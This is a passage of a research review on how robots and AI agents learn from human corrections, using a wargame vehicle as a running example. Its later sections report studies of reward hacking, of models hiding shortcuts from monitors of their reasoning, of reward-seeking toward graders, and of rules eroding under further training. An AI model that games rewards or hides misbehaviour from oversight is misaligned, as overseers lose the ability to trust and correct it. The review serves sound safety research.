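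*LaGEA* (2025) trained simulated robot arms by reinforcement learning, using feedback from a small vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. It reports that the feedback helped the arms generalise to different goal configurations.

### A learned judge

A designer can also carry over the ability to judge an agent's actions and let the agent practise in the new place. Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, did this in four steps:

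1. A policy trained on demonstrations attempts tasks in the training environments.
2. GPT-4 reads descriptions of these attempts, 20 steps at a time, and lists the steps that helped to complete the task.
3. A much smaller language model learns to make the same judgements.
4. The policy attempts tasks in new environments, the small model marks the helpful steps, and the policy trains to imitate them.

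One round of practice in new environments raised the share of completed tasks from 62.6% to 74.6% in a text version of a simulated household, from 45.8% to 49.3% in simulated science experiments, and from 57.5% to 62.8% in navigation through street photographs. A second round added between 0.7 and 1.9 points. When the policy practised only in the training environments, it completed 64.1% of the household tasks, so most of the household improvement came from practice in the new environments.

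The small model's judgements matched GPT-4's well in the household and science experiments, with F1 scores of 93.2 and 83.7 out of 100. F1 penalises both missed steps and false alarms. In street navigation the score was only 43.9, yet the policy still improved. Models produced all of the feedback, and the policy learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

This judge measures progress towards the instruction. If the instruction is to reach the bridge, it would probably mark a step into the village as helpful. To make it enforce the expert's prohibition, designers would also have to train it on experts' objections.

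### One sentence for a frozen robot

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied corrections they wrote themselves. Their robots used vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies had learned by imitation, and their weights were kept fixed during the experiment.

The researchers ran two such policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside their fine-tuning data. The tasks used new instructions in familiar scenes. One annotator sorted the instructions that each policy failed on into four types.

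| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but moves too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

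The correction method addresses only execution misalignment. A person watches a failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts the sentence into a push with a direction, a size and a time window. "More" stands for 50–80% of the largest step the robot's controller allows. A program adds the push to the policy's own movements during that window. A push can move the gripper lower, but it cannot direct the robot to a different bowl. Similarly, it could convey "keep further left" to a wargame vehicle but not "do not go through the village".

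The corrections recovered 65 of 139 failed runs on the 40 familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on the tasks with new instructions. Most of those 328 failures were of types that a push cannot repair. Only 64 involved execution misalignment, so the corrections recovered about half of these, although the researchers had written corrections for just 4 of the 13 instructions concerned.

The simulation tests replayed a correction only after a failure and did not include a second attempt without the correction. The policy completed 93.1% of its runs on familiar tasks, so some of the 65 recoveries were probably luck. Luck is less likely where the robot failed in the same way almost every time. On one new instruction, to put a black bowl in the top drawer, the correction recovered 9 of 10 failures.

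Replaying a correction in every run can also spoil runs that would have gone well. Kwon and colleagues express the change in the success rate as follows:

Δ = pρ − (1 − p)β

Here p is the share of runs that fail without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction turns into successes, and β is the share of successes that it turns into failures. One task was to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without the correction, the robot failed in 9 of 50 runs. The correction fixed 5 of these but made 8 of the 41 successful runs fail, so the success rate changed by Δ = 5/50 − 8/50 = −0.06, from 82% to 76%. The correction overgeneralised within a single task, as it was right for the run the person had watched but wrong for many others that began slightly differently.

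The method did better on a real robot arm after the researchers had moved its base. In each of two conditions with a familiar object, successful pick-and-place trials rose from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30. With a new object, they rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Here the program applied the correction in every trial, so these figures reflect any failures in trials that would have succeeded without it. The robot missed its grasp in a similar way throughout each failing set of ten trials, and a person took 40 to 80 seconds to write a separate correction for each set. The results therefore do not show whether a correction written for one set would have worked in another. On two longer tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, the robot succeeded in 0 of 30 trials with or without a correction.

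Kwon and colleagues stress that "Nothing is learned", because a program only replays what the person wrote, and each new task or change to the setting needs another sentence.

*RoboThink* (2026), in which an AI agent writes the corrections, found a similar limit. Feedback about a robot's motion corrected drift but not misunderstood instructions. For one policy, replacing the instruction after the robot had begun the wrong task led to success in only 7% of episodes. Success rose to 91% when the robot first retraced its movements, because this returned it to positions from which the policy could do the new task. Similarly, a wargame vehicle that is told to "go round" when it is already among the houses may need to reverse out before its policy can find the detour.

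### Corrections stored as text

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes Architect, a system that controls a real robot arm and saves people's corrections for later use. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program to control the arm, and the system uses no reinforcement learning. If the program fails, a person explains in ordinary language what went wrong, and the model rewrites it. The model also turns the correction into a "skill", a short document with advice, sample code and warnings, and reads all its stored skills before it writes another program.

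In one example, a participant wrote that the arm should "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf". The model generalised this advice into a skill for putting any object down on any surface. The skill lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stops when the arm detects a force of about 5 newtons, and only then opens the gripper.

Six participants corrected the robot while it placed a cup upright on a table. In the second task, placing a pasta box upright on a shelf, the robot asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial with an empty skill library and 0.83 times with skills from the participant's own first session. With those skills, three participants did not have to correct it. When the researchers ran the second task without human help, the robot failed for all six participants without the stored skills and succeeded for four with them.

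Three participants had given only one correction each during the first task, and two of them had the only two failures. The robot's grasps varied at random, so a weak grasp sometimes succeeded and the participant had no reason to correct it. The library then had no advice to offer when a similar grasp failed later. More corrections might have helped, but six people are too few to separate the effect of the number of corrections from the effect of their quality.

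Chen and colleagues chose two tasks with similar difficulties, so their experiment tests transfer between closely related tasks. It provides little evidence about overgeneralisation because they did not report a task on which the agent should have left a stored skill unused.

In an earlier system, a robot needed fewer corrections on new tasks when it stored reusable facts from past corrections than when it stored the corrected plans whole. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to extract these facts, such as that the robot has only one hand or that a user does not drink black coffee. On new tasks that depended on user preferences, the robot needed an average of 0.5 corrections with extracted facts and 1 with stored plans. On tasks that depended on common sense, such as sorting clothes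 after a lesson about sorting shoes, it needed 0 with facts and 1.5 with plans. Each figure comes from only a few trials.

The system also has to find the right note, and Zha and colleagues found that task descriptions were not always enough for this. A robot must move differently to hang an upright cup on a rack than to hang an upside-down one, so the program also compared images, and it had to match the cups by orientation rather than colour. A program that chose notes about villages by the map's colour would make the same mistake as the agent that had learned to avoid grey squares.

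Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, store corrections from several users together with the action and the object they concerned. To find notes for a new situation, their program calculates a weighted average of two similarities:

r = (λ₁ × similarity of actions + λ₂ × similarity of objects) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

Suppose a wargame agent plans to drive through the grounds of a hospital. One stored note is about driving through a village, with an action similarity of 1 and an object similarity of 0.4. Another is about parking at a hospital, with similarities of 0.3 and 1. If both weights are equal, the village note scores 0.7 and the parking note 0.65. If objects count twice as much as actions, the scores are 0.6 and about 0.77, and the parking note comes first. The weights therefore help determine which new situations a correction applies to, though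 the expert who wrote it never sees them.

Christie and colleagues also let the program store general advice that can apply to any action or object. If a user complains that the arm hit the table, the language model may add a note about keeping a safe height. A background process groups related notes, removes repetitions and contradictions, and combines the rest into broader advice and reusable code. On new tasks, this system succeeded more often than pretrained robot policies and systems that only recalled relevant feedback. It did not use reinforcement learning either.

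### Human-written and model-written corrections

In studies by Kwon and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, human correctors did better than the models that replaced them. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded on each of Architect's eight tasks after an expert or a vision-language model supplied corrections. Object positions and instruction wording varied between runs.

| Task | Human corrections | Model corrections |
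|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 8 | 8 |
| Block into basket | 7 | 7 |
| Baseball into bucket | 10 | 4 |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 8 | 0 |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 7 | 0 |
| Close a drawer | 9 | 4 |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 8 | 7 |
| Remove a cloth, then move the banana under it | 8 | 0 |

In total, the robot succeeded in 65 of 80 runs with human corrections and 30 of 80 with model corrections. The two kinds of correction worked equally well on the two simplest tasks. On the other tasks, people noticed problems that were hard to see in camera images, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above a surface. They also knew how objects behave, and could advise the robot to close its gripper slowly so that a baseball would not slip.

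In Kwon and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5 mini was shown the same failures and wrote corrections in the same format, but it recovered none of them in up to ten attempts. The researchers think people were better at judging how far the robot had missed and when. But GPT-5 mini is a small model and had only a simple prompt, while the human correctors had designed the method. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly and often understood the task but misjudged heights, angles or timing. This evidence is only indirect, because someone can steer a robot badly and still give useful comments on a video.

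In Colas and colleagues' study, the artificial learner gained more from model-written advice than from human-written advice, but the advice was about the rules of simple video games, which a model can work out and state clearly. Architect's corrections were about physical details that people see better than models do, and a strong language model interpreted them. An expert's advantage may be smaller in a wargame, because a program can give a model the exact position of every unit. The expert would still have an advantage when a correction depends on something outside the simulation, such as how much delay a commander will accept to spare a village.

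### Applied once, trained in or stored

Some systems apply a correction once, some train on it, and some store it as text. No study here gave the same corrections to all three kinds, so their success rates cannot be compared directly. The three kinds also differ in what they require of their users.

A push added to a frozen policy works immediately and requires no training, but someone has to decide when to use it again. In the microwave task, using it every time was worse than never using it.

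Training a correction into a policy's weights usually takes many examples, but the correction can then work when nobody is there to comment, provided the policy has not come to depend on comments as part of its input. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, used 112 tasks to train a separate network that edits a robot policy's movements. On 18 tasks that the editor had not trained on, success rose from 23.3% to between 50.0% and 57.6%, depending on the training method. With more training tasks, the editor made more failing runs succeed and fewer successful runs fail, so variety reduced the kind of damage seen with the microwave. These corrections changed movements, and an expert's prohibition may not transfer between tasks in the same way.

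Training can also change a learned reward instead of the policy. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections over five stages, and the robot's reward changed after each one, so each new movement reflected everything the participant had written so far. The researchers had told participants which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, so they could measure whether the reward matched it.

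Stored text can change behaviour after a single correction, and an expert can read, edit or delete it. But something has to interpret the text in each new situation. Architect's language model does this whenever it writes a program. A conventional wargame policy, which takes in a map and outputs moves, cannot process a note about villages. Its designers would have to add a language model that turns the note into forbidden squares on each new map, or train the policy from the start to take written rules as input.

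## Misread, mistaken and gamed corrections

A correction can also fail on the same map where the expert gave it. The program that interprets the correction may misread it, the expert may have the facts wrong, or the agent may learn to avoid the criticism without changing the behavior that prompted it.

### Testing a reading before adopting it

Suppose a program misreads "do not go through the village" as a ban on everything north of the river, where both the village and the detour around it lie. The agent then proposes only southern routes, and the expert, who sees only those, may never write a comment that reveals the mistake. Instructions on how to write comments make misreadings rarer but do not eliminate them.

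Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, treat each reading as a guess that the agent has to test. Their main experiment is about recommending films. A simulated user has several hidden requirements, such as a genre and a range of years. The agent recommends three films at a time and receives a comment such as "I wanted something from the 90s". Their method, TRACE, keeps a list of accepted requirements, which is empty at first, and repeats these steps:

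1. The agent picks a requirement that is not yet on the list, preferably one that it extracted from an earlier comment.
2. It recommends films that meet this requirement and all the accepted ones.
3. If the user's comment contradicts these requirements, the agent drops the new one.
4. If the comment only mentions something else that is missing, the agent saves that as a candidate for later and continues the test.
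5. After a set number of recommendations without a contradiction, the agent adds the requirement to its list.

For example, while the agent is testing "from the 1980s", the comment about the 90s contradicts it, but "I wanted a comedy" does not.

If each recommendation exposes a wrong requirement with probability q, the requirement goes undetected through m recommendations with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. With q = 0.3, that probability is 17% after 5 recommendations and about 0.5% after 15.

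Li and colleagues compared TRACE with several ways of prompting a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which received the same information from the comments. When each method was limited to showing the user 20 recommendations, TRACE ended with a satisfactory one in 73% of runs, compared with at most 42% for prompting. With a limit of 60, the figures were 86% and at most 48%.

They also tested having the agent adopt every reading at once. In some runs, they deliberately replaced a share of the readings with wrong ones, such as the wrong decade. Here, TRACE ran up to 15 tests per requirement. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a satisfactory recommendation.

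| Readings replaced with wrong ones | TRACE | Best method that adopts readings at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Testing takes up the user's time because every test is another recommendation to comment on. With one test per requirement, TRACE succeeded in 65% of runs after an average of 4.4 comments. With a limit of 20 recommendations, three tests per requirement worked slightly better than five (78% against 73%) because five used up more of the limit. A wargame expert would have to watch several more runs before the agent adopted one sentence of feedback.

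The content of the comments still helps the agent choose what to test, even though the agent does not trust it immediately. In a code-breaking game with 60 possible requirements, an agent that used comments only to detect contradictions tested 51 requirements on average and succeeded in 74% of runs. An agent that also used them to choose what to test next needed 18 tests and succeeded in 99% of runs.

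TRACE relies on recognising contradictions correctly. In the film task, the comments followed fixed templates, and hand-written rules detected the contradictions. When Li and colleagues replaced these rules with Qwen3-4B in the version that does not extract requirements, the share of runs in which the user accepted any recommendation fell from 57% to 21%. A current frontier model would probably do better, but an expert's free comments would also be harder to interpret than templates. TRACE can also catch a wrong reading only if the expert writes something that contradicts it. If the agent shows only southern routes and the expert writes "too slow", the comment does not contradict the mistaken ban on northern routes, so the ban passes the test.

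A requirement can also pass because it does no harm in the present case. If the best detour runs west of the village, "keep to the west" will never provoke an objection on this map. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for the version without extraction allows such extra requirements, as long as at least one best solution meets them. But an agent that applied "keep to the west" to other maps would overgeneralise.

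An agent can interpret feedback correctly and still fail to act on it. In a travel-planning test, TRACE identified all the user's requirements in 84% of cases with Qwen3-4B and 86% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The plans Qwen3-4B then wrote passed every check in 16% of cases, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### Checking whether the expert is right

TRACE checks its interpretation of a person's feedback against further comments from the same person, so it cannot detect when that person is mistaken. For example, an expert may write "the bridge is down" after engineers have repaired it. Agents that can unlearn bad advice, such as the simulated footballers, evaluate it by the reward, so they would also discard a sound prohibition that lowered their reward.

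Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, have the agent check a correction against what it can observe. Their agent does household tasks in a simulated world that it experiences only through text. A simulated person tells it where an object is, and the agent can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the place or ask the person. It chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. If π is the probability that the claim is true, then:

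cost of accepting = (1 − π) × loss from accepting a false claim

cost of rejecting = π × loss from rejecting a true claim

If an inspection always settles the matter, the only loss is the effort of inspecting, and the same is true of asking someone who always answers correctly. The table shows the losses when either mistake deducts 1 point, a question deducts 0.25 and an inspection deducts 0.10.

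| Probability that the claim is true | Accept | Reject | Ask | Inspect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Inspect |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Accept |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Reject |

In one task, the agent had to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the person claimed that the saltshaker was in cabinet 2. The agent had no evidence either way, so it went to look. The cabinet was closed, so the agent opened it and found a glass bottle and a plate. It rejected the claim but drew no conclusions about places it had not inspected.

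Cheng and colleagues built 972 corrections for 162 starting points, pairing each true correction with a false one. An agent that always accepts or always rejects corrections is right half the time. The agent that inspected places in the simulated world was right every time, but this was almost guaranteed because the world lists everything in any place the agent inspects. When the researchers stopped the agent from treating an object's absence from the list as evidence, it no longer rejected any false corrections.

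A more demanding test used simulated people whose answers could be missing or wrong. The agent estimated π from how often each object had appeared in each place in the training data, so it could skip the inspection when a claim was very likely or very unlikely. It made 4 mistakes in 340 cases, and 4 in another 308 when the researchers repeated the experiment from new starting points. In the repeat, an agent that judged claims by the same estimates alone, without inspecting or asking, made 32 mistakes. Compared with an agent that always inspected, the selective agent saved the equivalent of 0.56 actions per case in the first experiment and 0.66 in the repeat.

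The experiment, which had no human participants, did not establish whether inspecting adds anything to asking. The selective agent's total penalty for effort and mistakes was 0.21 points lower than that of an agent that could ask but not inspect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher. All the agents also completed every task, so mistaken corrections only slowed them down.

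### Resisting errors and resisting corrections

Cheng and colleagues note that research on correcting robots usually assumes the correction is right. A robot that makes the same assumption may replace one planning error with another. Language-model researchers call uncritical agreement with a user's false statement sycophancy. They also measure the opposite fault, stubborn rejection of a valid correction, and Cheng and colleagues cite a study of questions about images that showed a trade-off between the two.

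The main objection to checking is that the agent's own evidence may be faulty. An agent that knows villages only as grey squares won't recognize one drawn as a black outline, so it will reject the correction it most needs. The household agent avoided this problem only because its observations were always complete and correct. A related problem appears in the last row of the table, where the agent rejects an unlikely claim without checking it. Corrections often seem unlikely to the agent, since it might not have made the mistake if it had expected them.

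Designers can make the agent less likely to reject corrections by setting a larger loss for rejecting a true correction than for accepting a false one. Suppose an expert warns that a village is inhabited. Accepting a false warning causes a needless detour, a loss of 2 points. Rejecting a true one endangers civilians, and the designers might set that loss at 100 points. If π is the probability that the warning is true, the expected loss is 2(1 − π) for accepting it and 100π for rejecting it, so the agent should accept the warning whenever π exceeds 2/102, or about 2%.

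In the wargame, the agent may be unable to check whether anyone lives in the village without sending the vehicle into it. The instruction "do not go through the village" also doesn't state a fact that the agent could check. It would be sensible for the agent to check factual claims and report what it finds, but to obey a prohibition until the expert withdraws it. The agent would then obey mistaken prohibitions too, but these usually cause only a needless detour.

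### Avoiding the penalty instead of the act

Even when the expert is right and the system interprets the comment correctly, the agent may still avoid the penalty without changing its behaviour. Suppose a language model commands the wargame vehicle and writes a report after each mission, and a program subtracts 2 points for every village step the report mentions. The short road earns 8 − 4 = 4 points with an honest report and 8 with a report that leaves out the village, while the detour earns 6. Training on this reward therefore favours taking the short road and leaving the village out of the report.

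*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to what the model wrote while reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

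Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during the run, although anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

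Experts who correct agents have a similar reason to keep explanations out of the reward. In an after-action review, the assessor works out what went wrong from a diagram of the moves the agent considered. If the designers penalised the agent for what such explanations reveal, later explanations might reveal less. The designers can instead use an explanation to find a fault, then base the penalty on recorded behaviour, such as a vehicle's position.

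Most wargame policies produce no text, but they can still exploit whatever measures their behaviour, as Osei's cleaning agent did when it hid dirt from the sensor. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built automatic detectors for such behaviour in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the cases of this behaviour. One detector compares the training reward with a separate measure of what the designers want. For the village, this would mean counting entries independently of the program that imposes the penalty.

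### Agents that follow their grader

An agent can also obey a correction only because it expects its grader to reward obedience. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model and one that has adopted the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the expert cannot tell them apart by watching graded missions.

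To separate the two, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader by training them on invented documents. In one pair, the first copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty, and the second learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

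The models came from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At a late stage, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the models also sided more with the grader as training continued, although the strength of the trend varied by test. In a separate experiment, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

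The forum post *why do models task game* reports that for DeepSeek v4 Pro, too, whether it exploits a task depends partly on what it believes about oversight and the grader's ability.

These results complicate the advice to train on more varied situations. The CoinRun agent learned to pursue the coin in more varied levels because running to the end no longer brought reward. But a model that correctly predicts its grader's judgements scores well in every training situation, so more variety does not penalise it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training, even predicts that variety favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

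The concern applies mainly to language models in the commander's place, because a small policy whose only input is a map is unlikely to represent a grader at all. A language model might avoid villages only when a mission looks like an exercise that someone will score. The o3 experiment does not show how common this is in released models, which receive further training.

### Written rules under later training

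Designers usually keep training an agent after correcting it, and the later training may reward what the correction forbids. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well models keep following written rules when this happens. They suggest that such training could be one factor behind recent incidents in which models broke rules they knew, such as an attack by OpenAI agents on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

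The researchers first taught the language model gpt-oss-20b a short written constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. This process, called character training, used documents about the rules, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded the model for following the rules. The researchers then trained the model in two ways that rewarded breaking a rule. One rewarded answers to harmful requests that came in a particular format, and the other used coding tasks in which the model could earn reward by exploiting flaws.

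Character training slowed the first kind of rule-breaking but did not prevent it. Halfway through the later training, models with character training gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that format, compared with 82% for the model without it. By the end, the rates were about the same. When the researchers continued to reward following the constitution on some of the other requests, the final rate was 65%. The slowdown was about as large in a model that had learned a constitution without the harm rule, so that rule does not explain it.

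Character training also did not stop the models from learning to exploit the coding tasks. Rewarding good answers to questions about the constitution during the same training did not reduce the exploitation either, even though some of those questions were about not gaming a metric.

The models did not seem to have forgotten their rules. Those with character training preceded 92% of their harmful answers with reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small. The model without character training did this for 34% of its harmful answers. A wargame commander might similarly reason that a few houses do not count as a village. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for such arguments during training, which would work only as long as nobody penalises the model for writing them down. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring the rate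 of harmful answers back near its earlier level.

Some effects of the character training persisted in behaviour that the later training did not reward. After learning to exploit coding tasks, the character-trained models still exploited a set of short written tasks about half as often as the model without character training. After the training on harmful requests, their rate of lying barely rose, while the other model's increased.

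The researchers also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the rules, or none, and found little difference in how well the rules withstood later training. Earlier studies found that explaining rules helps a model apply them in new situations. An expert who adds "because villages hold civilians" may therefore help the agent recognise other cases without making the rule more resistant to later training. However, the study used one fairly small model, trained it only once on each constitution, and rewarded rule-breaking far more directly than most training would.

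The wargame's original reward would work against a prohibition more mildly, since it gives 8 for the village road and 6 for the detour. If the designers later retrain the vehicle to arrive faster and leave out the penalty, they will again reward it for driving through villages. To avoid this, they would have to keep the penalty or constraint on maps where the faster route runs through a village. In the coding experiment, rewarding the agent for following the rule only in conversation did not stop it from breaking the rule where doing so was rewarded.
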